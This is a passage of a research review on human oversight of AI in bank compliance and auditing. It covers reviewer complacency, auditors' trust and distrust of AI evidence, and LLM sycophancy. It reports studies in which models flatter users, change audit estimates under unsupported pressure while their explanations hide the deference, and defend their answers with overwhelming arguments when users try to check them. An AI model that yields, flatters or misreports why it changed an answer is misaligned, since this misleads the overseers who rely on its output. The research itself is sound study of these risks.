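If the team grows complacent and its catch rate halves from 80% to 40%, the number of errors that get through triples from 4 to 12. That is still far below the original 100, so a manager who compares this year's errors with those from before the assistant was introduced will see a large improvement and no sign of complacency.

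The override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change, would not help much either. It would fall from 1.6% to 0.8%, but it would fall just as far if reviewers stayed vigilant and the AI made half as many errors. To tell these cases apart, the team would need to know how many errors there were to catch, which is why teams seed errors.

The table assumes that reviewers never override a correct output, but real reviewers do. In the DeepMind study, even workers who saw the AI's full reasoning got about 15% of the sentences wrong when its verdict was correct, although those sentences were unusually hard. If the complacent team wrongly changed 1% of the 980 correct ratings, it would add about ten errors and finish with 22, slightly more than if nobody had checked. At 9%, the whole benefit of the assistant would disappear. Reviewers who distrust AI, as some auditors do, may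 catch more of its mistakes but also wrongly change more of its correct answers.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) observed this trade-off among 2,784 people who checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. The researchers had written the supposed AI suggestions and planted errors in them. People with more negative attitudes to AI rejected more correct figures, but they also caught more wrong ones and were more accurate overall. But suspicion was especially useful here because four of the seven suggestions that counted toward the results were wrong, and it would be less useful with an assistant that errs 2% of the time.

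The same experiment shows why the 12 remaining errors may be worse than a random 12 out of the original 100. Participants caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Suppose ten of the assistant's 20 errors are slips such as confused digits and ten are misapplied rules. At those rates, reviewers would catch about eight of the slips and three of the rule errors, so seven of the nine that remain would be rule errors. The supplier draft's misleading use of the certificate is an error of this kind. Compliance officers should know the rules better than the participants, who were online workers given a short tutorial, but they would probably still find typing errors easier to catch.

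Machine errors are also more likely to share a cause. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research on data labelling in which errors were more systematic when people corrected a machine's suggestions than when they worked alone. A hundred human errors might be scattered across all kinds of supplier, while 12 machine errors might all concern customer data held abroad, concentrating the damage there. But once somebody finds the pattern, one correction to the assistant's instructions could remove them all.

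An error count also leaves out how much harm each error does. If the 12 errors were on average more than about eight times as harmful as the original 100, the team would be worse off with the assistant. This is quite possible if most of the original errors were "low" risks rated "medium", and one of the 12 involves a supplier that loses the bank's customer data. Oversight functions exist partly to catch such errors when everybody else has accepted them, and the fall from 100 errors to 12 does not show whether the reviewers still can.

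### Does the skill to object fade?

Complacent reviewers could in principle start checking again at any time, but a reminder to be careful will not be enough if they have lost the skill or never learned it.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish relying on a wrong answer in a particular case from a lasting habit of letting AI replace one's own judgement. They argue that losing a narrow skill, such as fast mental arithmetic, matters little because calculators are highly reliable. LLMs, however, may weaken reasoning, writing and judgement together, and people need these abilities to notice when an LLM is wrong.

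This argument depends partly on LLMs being unreliable, so it weakens somewhat as they improve. It weakens less for oversight work, because an objector's skill matters most when the machine has failed, even if failures become rare. But the argument shows only a risk of lasting skill loss, and measurements of such loss among compliance staff would be much stronger evidence.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a related experiment that recorded electrical activity in people's brains while they wrote essays. The results suggested that AI assistance immediately reduces mental effort. Assistants are meant to save effort, though, and a person who works less hard with one may be just as capable without it. In research cited by Beck and colleagues, people performed better while working with AI but were more bored and less motivated when they went back to working alone. A compliance officer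 in that state might skim a file they had to review without AI, even if their skills were intact. In experiments cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had written with an LLM continued to produce similar phrasing after they lost access to it. That is a lasting change in habit, but it doesn't show that their judgement got worse.

DeepMind's workers are a partial counterexample. Their unaided accuracy rose by more than seven points between the first and last rounds. Most of the groups in between had worked with some form of AI assistance, so assistance evidently did not stop the pool as a whole from improving. But the study did not compare people who had practised with AI to those who had practised without it, and some of the weaker workers may have dropped out. The workers also had to judge every sentence themselves, which is better practice than approving a finished draft.

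The risk is probably greater for junior staff than for experienced officers. Someone who has read 500 security certificates knows that their scope is often narrower than the supplier implies. A new officer would normally learn this from routine files, which are the first ones a bank will give to an LLM. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* similarly argues that the shift from "doing" to "overseeing" in Microsoft's survey may leave people fewer chances to develop judgement. The loss would not show for several years, because the bank would still have senior officers who trained without AI and could recognise the assistant's errors.

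Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study of the assistant's effects in the Los Angeles court, which may provide better evidence. To detect a loss of skill, they would need to have staff review some cases without the assistant at the start and end of the study, and compare their results with those of staff who never had it. Newly hired staff would be the most informative group because they have the most left to learn.

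## Do auditors become less sceptical when evidence comes from AI?

Auditing has the longest record of experiments on people trained to be sceptical, and the results only partly support the worry that AI makes them complacent. In the best-known experiments, auditors gave AI evidence too little weight. That evidence contradicted the client's figures, so discounting it made the auditors more lenient with the client. In other experiments, auditors accepted automated work that they would have questioned if a colleague had done it.

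### How researchers measure scepticism

One common measure of scepticism is the Hurtt Professional Skepticism Scale, a questionnaire about traits such as a questioning mind and a readiness to suspend judgement. Some audit firms use it in training, telling staff their scores and urging low scorers to be more sceptical. Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey tested this practice in *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms' Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*. Participants filled in the questionnaire and, a week later, examined two cases in which a customer's account of a debt did not match the client's records. The training improved their judgments and led to more sceptical actions. But the scale measures general traits, so a high score doesn't show whether an auditor will question a particular client or AI system.

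The distinction between sceptical judgment and sceptical action comes from a 2009 model by the accounting researcher Mark Nelson, in which an auditor's knowledge, traits and incentives shape both. Experimenters usually measure action, by giving auditors a case with a problem in it and asking how large a correction they would propose to the client's accounts, or whether they would do more testing. Researchers score more challenge as better, which is reasonable only when the problem is real. An auditor who demanded extra tests on every account would score well, even though that would make an audit impractical.

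### Auditors who discount a correct warning

Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) found in *Man Versus Machine* that auditors proposed smaller corrections when evidence against the client came from their firm's AI system instead of a human specialist. The 2019 working-paper version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment with 170 senior auditors, with about four years' experience on average, at the four largest firms.

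The client was a fictional bank that seemed to have set aside too little for bad loans, which would overstate its earnings by $28 million. The bank and its auditors disagreed about the value of the property behind the loans. The audit firm had updated old appraisals with three price indices, while the bank had used only the two that gave the most aggressive values. All the auditors saw the same evidence from their firm, but some read that it came from the firm's own valuation specialists and others that it came from an AI system called Amadeus. The researchers also varied whether the bank's method applied market data uniformly or relied on loan officers' judgement.

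| How the bank updated its values | Average correction, human specialists | Average correction, AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform use of market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Loan officers' judgement | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

With the uniform method, auditors proposed 71% of the full correction when the contradicting evidence came from the specialists and 40% when it came from the AI. With the loan officers' method, the difference between the two sources was not statistically significant. Yet the bank's managers were just as free to inflate the figure with the uniform method, since they could choose which indices to use. Auditors had a higher opinion of the bank's evidence when the method was uniform, whichever source contradicted it, but this led to smaller corrections only when that source was the AI.

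The researchers excluded 29 people who gave wrong answers about who had supplied the evidence or how the bank had made its estimate. With them included, the finding that the bank's method mattered more in the AI group is no longer statistically significant, even on the researchers' one-tailed tests, which make a predicted result easier to confirm. Only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit. By the time of its 2024 transparency report, KPMG had given all its UK auditors an AI chat tool and used automated transaction scoring on nearly 900 UK audits, according to *Professional Judgment and AI Governance in Audit and Sustainability Assurance*. The size of the gap in 2019 is therefore a poor guide to how auditors behave now.

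A newer study suggests that some of the aversion has persisted as AI has become less novel. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026, *Contemporary Accounting Research*) reports two experiments. Experienced auditors first ranked their professional skills, and most placed data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about their weakest skills and others about their strongest. Next they assessed an aggressive discount rate that a client's managers had proposed for converting expected future income into a value today. A valuation specialist told all of them that the rate was aggressive, and the advice differed only in whether the specialist had relied on AI heavily or lightly.

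Moone (2026), in *Study*, reports two experiments with auditors recruited through several major audit firms in the Netherlands, both run in person with pen and paper. Auditors who had written about their weaknesses discounted a specialist's advice when it relied heavily on AI. They also rated the specialist as less competent, although the specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same throughout. Auditors who had written about their strengths did not discount the advice. The second experiment added a neutral group who wrote about their commute. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave AI-reliant advice more weight than this group did.

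Peecher and colleagues conclude that the auditors were protecting their self-regard. Firms keep praising digital skills, so advice that relies on AI reminds experienced auditors that their own expertise may be losing value. One of the researchers told Moone that the effects "came out really strong", though neither article gives their size.

The specialist was right in every version of the case, so anything that made auditors rely on the advice looked like an improvement. If the specialist's AI had wrongly approved the client's rate, the same writing exercise might have made auditors more willing to approve it too. The researchers would need to test bad advice to find out whether confident auditors judge AI better or simply defer to it more. Even without that test, a firm might be tempted to adopt the exercise because it is inexpensive.

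### Why distrust is not scepticism

Peecher and colleagues found that defensive reactions to AI made auditors less sceptical and more willing to accept aggressive estimates. This is because scepticism involves examining evidence from every source, including the client's managers, who often have a stake in the figure, whereas distrust of AI only reduces the weight given to one source. If an auditor sets aside the AI's estimate without replacing it with other evidence, the managers' estimate is usually the only one left.

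Whether distrust does any good depends on what the AI reported and whether it was right.

| The AI's output | If the auditor relies on it | If the auditor ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts managers, correctly | Challenges a real error | Misses the error |
| Contradicts managers, wrongly | Challenges a sound figure | Accepts a sound figure |
| Supports managers, correctly | Accepts a sound figure | May spend time on needless checks |
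| Supports managers, wrongly | Misses a real error | May find the error by checking |

Both audit experiments tested only the top row. In Beck and colleagues' study of greenhouse gas figures, by contrast, suspicious participants did better because more than half of the AI suggestions that counted were wrong. These results don't show whether distrust is good or bad in general.

Surveys of auditors' attitudes have the same limitation. Alliance Manchester Business School's *AI cannot replace human judgement in accounting, ICAS study shows* reports that 72% of accounting professionals fear that generative AI could produce errors or reach incorrect decisions. In a survey by the audit software company Caseware, cited by Peecher and colleagues, 88% of auditors thought AI tools could undermine professional judgement. These worries don't necessarily make auditors more sceptical, since a worried auditor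 might stop reading the AI's output instead of testing it against the invoices.

The same applies in compliance. Suppose the LLM's draft had correctly warned that the supplier's certificate did not cover the subcontractor. An officer who thinks "these tools flag everything" could dismiss the warning and sign. The officer's high override rate and low opinion of the software would look like independence, but the payments department would get its signature without a challenge.

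### Experiments that found too much trust

Peters (2022), in *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, found that auditors were less sceptical of work by automated tools than of the same work by a member of the audit team. Peters attributes this to automation bias. Putting auditors in a "counterarguing" mindset, in which they look for reasons to disagree, reduced the effect.

Part of the problem may be that auditors receive the work finished, whether AI or a person did it. In *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, Li, Brazel and colleagues (2023) gave 173 senior auditors in the Netherlands a case about a company division with growing sales. Charts of budgets, industry trends and earlier years fitted the growth, but another chart showed a sharp fall in measures such as the number of employees and the size of the premises. That mismatch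 could mean the division was inventing sales.

Some auditors helped develop the charts, while others received identical charts from a colleague. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that 54% of those who helped develop the charts said more work was needed and took the matter to their boss or the company's management, while 26% of those who received them said more work was needed.

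Li and colleagues attribute the gap to psychological ownership, the feeling that a piece of work is one's own and that one is responsible for following it up. A short memo on how the colleague had built the charts made the auditors who inherited them more sceptical. The study did not involve AI, but a compliance officer who opens an LLM's draft also inherits analysis they did not do. A similar memo could list the documents the model had compared and those it had left out. The memo would have to make any omissions clear, because a long list of completed checks might reassure an officer who would otherwise have opened the file.

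### What generative AI adds

An LLM that takes over the analysis could also make auditors care less about the work that remains. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, plan to test this in two experiments with about 120 auditors each. They base their prediction on self-determination theory, which says that people are motivated when they feel in control, competent and connected to others. An auditor who watches a chatbot do the analysis and then records its answer may feel less of all three.

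In the second experiment, auditors will assess a bank's loan losses, either alone or with a ChatGPT-type tool that does most of the work. They will then review a different client without the tool. That client's file will contain some obvious problems and others that auditors can find only by connecting several pieces of information. If the tool reduces motivation, its users should miss more of the hidden problems. The experiment is still only a proposal, and when the researchers wrote it they knew of no evidence on how generative AI affects the quality of auditors' judgement.

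In an earlier paper, Peters looked for a loss of vigilance in later tasks and did not find one, which gives some reason to doubt the prediction. However, the paper dates from December 2022, before most audit teams had generative tools.

The most direct evidence on dissent is encouraging. *You've Got a Chatbot Friend in Me* examines whether auditors speak up about issues that need follow-up, which they are often reluctant to do, especially when they work remotely. Auditors were more likely to speak up when they used a generative AI chatbot, and the effect was larger for remote workers. The chatbot also made auditors less likely to raise an issue that made no difference to the audit. This is better than a general rise in objections, because a manager who hears fewer false alarms has more reason to listen to the next concern. But the chatbot presumably gave sound guidance in both cases. A chatbot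 that wrongly called a serious issue trivial might keep auditors quiet about it.

*Navigating Professional Skepticism in the Age of AI* offers weaker evidence, drawn from interviews and written answers from seven junior auditors in Sweden. Some of their responses showed signs of automation bias and concern that AI was gradually displacing independent thinking. The auditors felt confident about challenging AI outputs where firms kept encouraging questions, but their confidence varied from person to person where guidance stopped after the first weeks of the job. Seven people describing their own habits can't show how common any of this is, and firms that encourage questions may also hire more confident people.

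### What decides which error occurs

In the experiments whose findings on trust seem to conflict, the auditors' mistakes all saved work or avoided an argument with the client. Auditors who discounted the AI's evidence accepted the client's figure, those who inherited the charts mostly did not pursue the warning, and those who relied on automated tools looked less hard for problems.

If this is the cause, auditors will tend to accept AI output that supports management and discount output that contradicts it. They might not notice the inconsistency, because they could explain accepting the output as trust in technology and discounting it as professional caution. A test would have the same AI support management in some cases and contradict it in others, with the same error rate in each. Commerford and colleagues did not test this, because their AI always contradicted management. Their results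 do suggest that auditors are most likely to discount a warning when the client's figures look objective and orderly.

Pressure from superiors or clients could strengthen this tendency. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) reviews experiments in which auditors were more willing to approve a seriously misstated balance after a superior told them to, and others in which client pressure reduced the corrections they proposed. In Wang's own experiment, LLMs acting as auditors also gave in to a superior but mostly resisted the client's finance chief.

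Explanations seem to increase reliance on AI. *On humans and AI* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues, 2026) found that people facing a financial reporting dilemma followed a model's advice if it came with an explanation and tended to discount it otherwise. An explanation could help an auditor who would otherwise dismiss a correct warning. But Google DeepMind's fact-checking study found that showing the AI's reasoning made people less accurate when its verdict was wrong.

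Familiarity probably matters as well. The University of Hamburg's *AI in auditing* reports that auditors' views of AI's benefits depend on their position, their experience and especially their involvement in digital projects. That fits the finding that auditors who feel weak in digital skills resist AI advice. As AI becomes routine in auditing, this resistance may fade, and over-reliance may become the more common problem.

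Clients seem fairly comfortable with AI evidence. Wisconsin School of Business' *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 115 financial executives valued a patent after seeing background data and an auditor's estimate. Among executives whose fictional company also used AI, valuations were nearly 20% closer to the auditor's estimate when it came from an AI system than when it came from a person, a difference of about $1 million. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Audit Evidence on Auditor-Client Negotiations*, client managers also offered larger concessions before negotiating when AI evidence supported the correction, provided the size of the correction was within the range they expected. An auditor who sets aside the AI's figure may therefore be abandoning a correction that the client would have accepted.

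## Does a language model give way to pressure, or talk its user out of objecting?

In the audit experiments, researchers fixed the AI's evidence in advance, so every auditor read the same thing. A real LLM's answer can change with the wording of the question and with what people say afterwards. Models sometimes abandon a sound estimate because a colleague disagrees, and sometimes defend a doubtful one when a user tries to check it. They also flatter users, which can leave people more confident in views they have not tested.

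### Why training produces agreement

After an LLM has learned from text, developers usually adjust it using people's opinions of its answers. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and further training pushes the LLM toward high-scoring answers. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, agreeing will raise an answer's score. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues that found this preference in existing rating data.

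*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training can enlarge the bias. In the standard model of how raters compare answers, the gap between two answers' scores determines how often raters prefer one to the other. If the gap is one point, they prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. Training in effect multiplies the LLM's original probability of giving an answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%. Here r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores.

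Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and answers that agree with it always score one point more than answers that correct it. The formula then gives these rates of agreement:

| Agreement before RLHF | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 17% |

At β = 1, an LLM that was evenly split between agreeing with a user's mistake and correcting it ends up agreeing as often as raters preferred agreement. Under stronger pressure, it agrees more often than that. An LLM that almost never agreed at first changes much less, so sycophancy should be worst on questions where the model is unsure. One such question is probably whether a gap in a supplier's certificate makes the risk "medium" or "high".

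Real scores vary from answer to answer. Under light training pressure, whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the average scores. Under heavy pressure, a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps between agreement and correction were common and shifted the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score during training.

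### How a business team can get the assessment it wants

A user can get a favourable answer without asking for one. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini comment on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark from the user. Among the comparisons that showed a difference, the comments were more positive with the remark in 94.7% of cases when the user said they really liked the work, 79.5% when they claimed to have written it, and 2.2% when they said they really disliked it. If the remarks had made no difference, all three figures would have been near 50%.

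Suppose someone in the payments department asks the assistant to draft the supplier's risk assessment, and adds that the team is very happy with this supplier and hopes to sign by Friday. The draft reaches the compliance officer on the bank's standard template, without those comments. The officer then reads the department's preference as if it were neutral analysis. Nobody has lied, and the requester may not have meant to influence the rating.

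A bank can reduce this effect through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. When Naveed and Fain instructed the model to put accuracy ahead of agreement, the figure for work the user liked fell from 94.7% to 65.2%, a large improvement, though the model still leaned toward the user. The size of the effect could be quite different in supplier reviews, because commenting on a poem is very different from rating risk based on a file of several hundred pages.

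### An audit estimate under pressure

People can also pressure a model after it has answered. Wang had models play a senior associate on the audit of a fictional manufacturer. The six cases covered three reserves, for unpaid bills, obsolete stock and warranty claims, each with a large and a small gap between the company's figure and the audit team's expectation. In one case, the company had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected $1.9 million to $2 million. Wang tested twelve settings, each pairing a model with a level of reasoning effort. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (Gemma) and Alibaba (Qwen).

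Each model first gave its own estimate. When it had only management's explanation, its estimate stayed at or near the audit team's expectation. When management also supplied three supporting documents, estimates moved significantly toward management's figure in eleven of the twelve settings, so the models did respond to evidence.

Wang then sent 9,050 follow-up messages. Some were neutral requests to confirm the assessment. In the others, Wang told the model that someone thought its estimate was too high or too low and, without giving a reason, asked it to reconsider. That person was the engagement partner in charge of the audit, a fellow senior associate, a reviewer from another audit firm or the client's chief financial officer. The partner's disagreement shifted the average estimate significantly in nine of the twelve settings, and the associate's and the outside reviewer's each did so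 in seven. After a correction for running many tests, the counts fell to eight for the partner, three for the associate and six for the reviewer, so the evidence is weakest for the associate.

The next table shows the average change for five of the settings, as a percentage of the gap between management's figure and the middle of the audit team's expectation. Negative numbers are moves toward management.

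| Setting | Partner says "too high" | Partner says "too low" | Finance chief says "too high" | Finance chief says "too low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, low effort | 0 | +14 | 0 | +3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 | +30 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 | +30 | −12 | +4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | −59 | +77 | +3 | +71 |

For the unpaid bills, Sonnet's 20% move toward management's position would amount to about $220,000. The partner supervises the work, so it is reasonable to take a second look when the partner asks for one, but the partner had offered no information about whether customers would pay.

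The finance chief had much less success. When the chief called the estimate too high, the usual client complaint about a reserve, the GPT-6, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 settings did not lower it in any trial. Haiku 5.5 lowered it in about a third of trials and the two Qwen settings in about a quarter. Human auditors tend to concede more to clients, but that comparison is between different experiments because no people took Wang's test.

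Wang included the outside reviewer to find out whether the models were deferring to members of their own firm. They were not, since this reviewer moved estimates at least as much as the peer did. The models seem to have distinguished people with a stake in the answer from people without one, which is sensible, but a bank cannot simply count on it. Wang did not test anyone like the head of payments, who is a colleague of the compliance officer and also has a stake in the supplier. A model's only information about who is speaking is also what somebody has typed. Other research that Wang cites is less reassuring. In one study, a model that screened sales leads nearly always accepted the word of a salesperson with a stake in the outcome when the records disagreed.

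### Offers of promotion and employment

In some messages, the partner added that the model was the front runner for promotion to manager, or the finance chief praised the model's work and mentioned a job opening at the client. Compared with an irrelevant remark of similar length, these career hints made the models yield less, reducing movement in the desired direction by an average of 5.8% of the gap. They also made the models 41 percentage points more likely to refer the matter to a superior and 59 points more likely to mention a threat to independence or something similar.

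The model may have yielded less partly because it was praised. Both hints included praise, and an early version of the irrelevant remark, which implied that the partner approved of the work, reduced yielding without any inducement. The increase in referrals is harder to explain by praise.

The models also treated the two hints differently. Nearly every explanation from the OpenAI and Anthropic models described the client's job offer as a threat, but none of Opus 5.5's explanations described the promotion that way. Wang notes that the audit profession's ethics code makes a similar distinction. The distinction is less helpful in a second-line team, where the usual worry is the team's own boss, not a job with the supplier.

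### Why caution is not enough

The GPT-6 settings and Opus 5.5 moved almost entirely toward a larger reserve. Even if that caution suits an auditor, the estimates changed because somebody disliked them. With only management's explanation, GPT-6 Sol's estimates already matched the audit team's expectation. When it moved under pressure, it usually returned to about that expectation, so most of the moves probably came after documents had justified a lower figure, and the challenger's unsupported opinion cancelled the effect of that evidence.

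A reserve that is too large is also an error, because it understates this year's profit and managers can release the surplus later to make a bad year look better. Wang adds that if reviewers ask only whether an estimate is too low, such models will keep becoming more cautious and auditors will do unnecessary work.

A supplier review has the same problem. Suppose a model changes "medium" to "high" whenever a compliance officer says the rating is too low. It would do this for sound suppliers as well as bad ones, so the officer learns nothing about this supplier from the model's agreement, but may still cite it as a second opinion. In Wang's experiment, the models' explanations would have encouraged that mistake. When models revised an estimate, they usually worked it out again from the case materials, and only a minority of their explanations mentioned the person who had objected. Someone reading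 the final file would see that the officer and the model agreed, but not that the model had deferred to the officer.

Wang tested a single unexplained challenge on one kind of task, and the cases had no correct answers, so accuracy couldn't be measured. A finance chief who argued persuasively, or asked five times, might be more likely to change a model's answer. The choice of model does matter, but neither size nor reasoning effort predicted which models would move in both directions. A bank would have to test the model it uses, and test it again after an update.

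### Fraud warnings from people and models

People also give way to pressure, so it is fair to ask whether a model does so more than the person it helps or replaces. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) had seven LLMs and 1,201 American adults each advise a client about one of twelve investments. Six of the investments had clear signs of fraud, such as a promised return of 40% a year with no ups and downs. Some clients asked for an honest assessment, and others were already enthusiastic. Advisers who warned the client then faced more pressure, such as a claim that the client had done the research or that other people were investing.

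The models never endorsed a fraudulent investment in their first answer, while people endorsed 13% to 14%. Under pressure, between 16% and 26% of people dropped a warning they had given, compared with 0% to 8% for the models, depending on the type of fraud and the client's opening message. An enthusiastic opening message did not weaken the models' warnings, contrary to Powdthavee's prediction.

The human figures come from participants' own reports of whether they were still warning the client. When an LLM coded their written answers instead, the gap was much smaller, with between 4% and 12% of those who had an enthusiastic client dropping the warning. More than a quarter of the participants who faced pressure gave an unusable second answer, such as one that was too short or off topic. They were online participants with nothing at stake, so a fraud investigator would presumably do better.

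The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by 2.33 points on a scale from 0 to 5 after the first round of pressure, while those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly stronger. But even before any pressure, Gemini gave much milder warnings than the other models about legitimate but risky investments, a weakness that a test for sycophancy alone would miss.

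A model should also be least likely to give way to pressure when fraud is clear, because there is little doubt about the answer and safety training may make it less likely to endorse something harmful. The certificate in the supplier review is a subtler problem, closer to the cases where Shapira and colleagues would expect agreement to grow. Powdthavee's main test used no system prompt. In a further test, a prompt designed to maximise user satisfaction weakened the warnings by 0.44 points, although none disappeared. A business team that configured its own assistant could get milder warnings in the same way.

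### When the model argues back

A reviewer who doubts an LLM's answer will often question the LLM about it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study by Randazzo and colleagues in which management consultants from Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers examined 4,339 prompts and classified how GPT-4 responded when 72 consultants tried to check its work. Stackpole (2026) gives the sample as 244, apparently because the study also included consultants who did not try to check it.

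GPT-4 tended to defend its original recommendation more strongly as consultants kept questioning it. It began by adding statistics and analysis that supported the conclusion. If a consultant persisted, it apologised, praised the consultant's points and promised to be transparent, but kept the conclusion. Its replies to further questions combined claims to credibility, logical argument and friendly language about working together. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the volume of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

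A user could plausibly drop an objection this way, but the evidence is limited. Walsh does not report how many consultants accepted a bad recommendation because of GPT-4's arguments. Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, some of what the researchers call persuasion may just be a reasonable defence of a reasonable choice. Downes adds that an LLM told to "validate" its answer will imitate people, who often respond to that request by giving their reasons.

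The form of the challenge probably helps explain why models gave way to an audit partner but held out against a consultant, though the models and tasks also differed. The partner stated a position, and the model could agree by moving toward it. A consultant who asks for justification offers no alternative to agree with, so the most agreeable response may be a longer justification. When Naveed and Fain had a simulated user argue repeatedly for wrong answers, GPT-5.4-mini finished with the right answer to only 59.6% of the questions. When it was instructed to put accuracy first, it finished with the right answer to 81.9%.

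An officer who asks why the certificate is a strength may therefore get a defence of it, while one who calls it inadequate may get agreement. In both cases the officer still needs to read the certificate, and the researchers in Walsh's article likewise advise users to check facts outside the chat. They also suggest using a separate LLM to criticise the first one's output, which helps only if the second doesn't make the same mistakes.

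### What agreement does to the user

Flattery affects how people judge their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people, comparing advice that endorsed a person's behaviour in a dispute with advice that did not. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

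Telling participants that the advice came from an AI, not a person, did not reduce the effect, so labelling the draft may do little good. Participants who considered the adviser more objective were affected more strongly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of this research suggests that willingness to repair was lower partly because the sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

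These were quarrels with friends and family, but the head of payments could have a similar conversation about a compliance officer who is holding up a contract. An assistant that calls the frustration understandable, and never asks what the officer is worried about, would leave the head of payments more certain and less ready to compromise. The officer might get the same encouragement in a separate chat. Sycophancy strengthens whatever view the user brings, so it can harden an objection as well as prevent one. It damages oversight most when the officer's first impression is favourable, because the officer then never forms an objection.

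A sycophantic model can talk its user out of objecting without stating anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that even a perfectly rational person will become overconfident if the AI selects examples to fit that person's view and the person doesn't know it. Suppose a compliance officer thinks a supplier is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Of the relevant facts in the file, 80% would look good if the supplier were sound and 50% if it were not. Five good facts chosen at random should raise the officer's confidence that the supplier is sound from 50% to 91%. But an assistant that looks only for good facts would find five in either case, so an officer who knew how they were chosen would stay at 50%.

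Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people in a short guessing game. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. Many people in such games guess something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two. After each guess, an AI showed another set of numbers that followed the rule.

| How the AI chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
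|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

GPT-5.1's ordinary behaviour was about as unhelpful as deliberately confirming the user's guess. Training for agreement may be one cause, but the model may also have read a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it. Examples chosen to contradict the guess helped less than random ones, which is a reason for caution about using an AI as devil's advocate in a meeting. An officer might do better with a fair sample of the file than with the best case for either side. The game took about five minutes and nobody cared about the answer, so the effect on a professional with a whole file to read may be smaller.

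Naveed and Fain got milder results when they had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with differently instructed versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People changed their ratings in about 37% of discussions, and this rate did not differ significantly between versions. But they lost confidence in 13.9% of discussions with the version that put accuracy first, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary one. This difference was only borderline significant after a correction for multiple tests, but some loss of confidence is useful in a reviewer who is about to sign off.

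Participants also rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. The researchers could not tell whether people disliked its disagreement or its tone. Either way, if a bank chose its assistant by asking staff which one they liked, it would probably reject the version that was best at resisting pressure.

Longer use may affect whom people turn to for advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters with one of several AIs, and the rest were in a group without one. Participants normally preferred advice from close friends and family to advice from AI. This preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with a sycophantic AI than with a neutral one, mainly because users felt that the AI understood them.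 The effect is small and concerns private life, but if it carries over to work, a compliance officer with a half-formed doubt would be slightly more likely to take it to the assistant instead of a colleague who might share it.

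## Is a second opinion still independent if both reviewers use the same model?

A second reviewer adds protection only by catching what the first one missed. If the compliance officer and internal audit read the same model-written summary, they may both miss what it leaves out, which would weaken the second review. How much weaker it gets depends on how similar the reviewers' mistakes already were and whether the model makes each of them better at the job.

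### The chance that both reviewers miss

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a problem with probability p. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability p². If they tend to miss the same problems, their misses have a correlation r above zero, and the probability that both miss becomes:

p² + r·p(1−p)

The second term is the covariance of their misses, the amount by which joint misses exceed what chance alone would produce. With p = 0.2, the formula gives these results:

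| Correlation r | Both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
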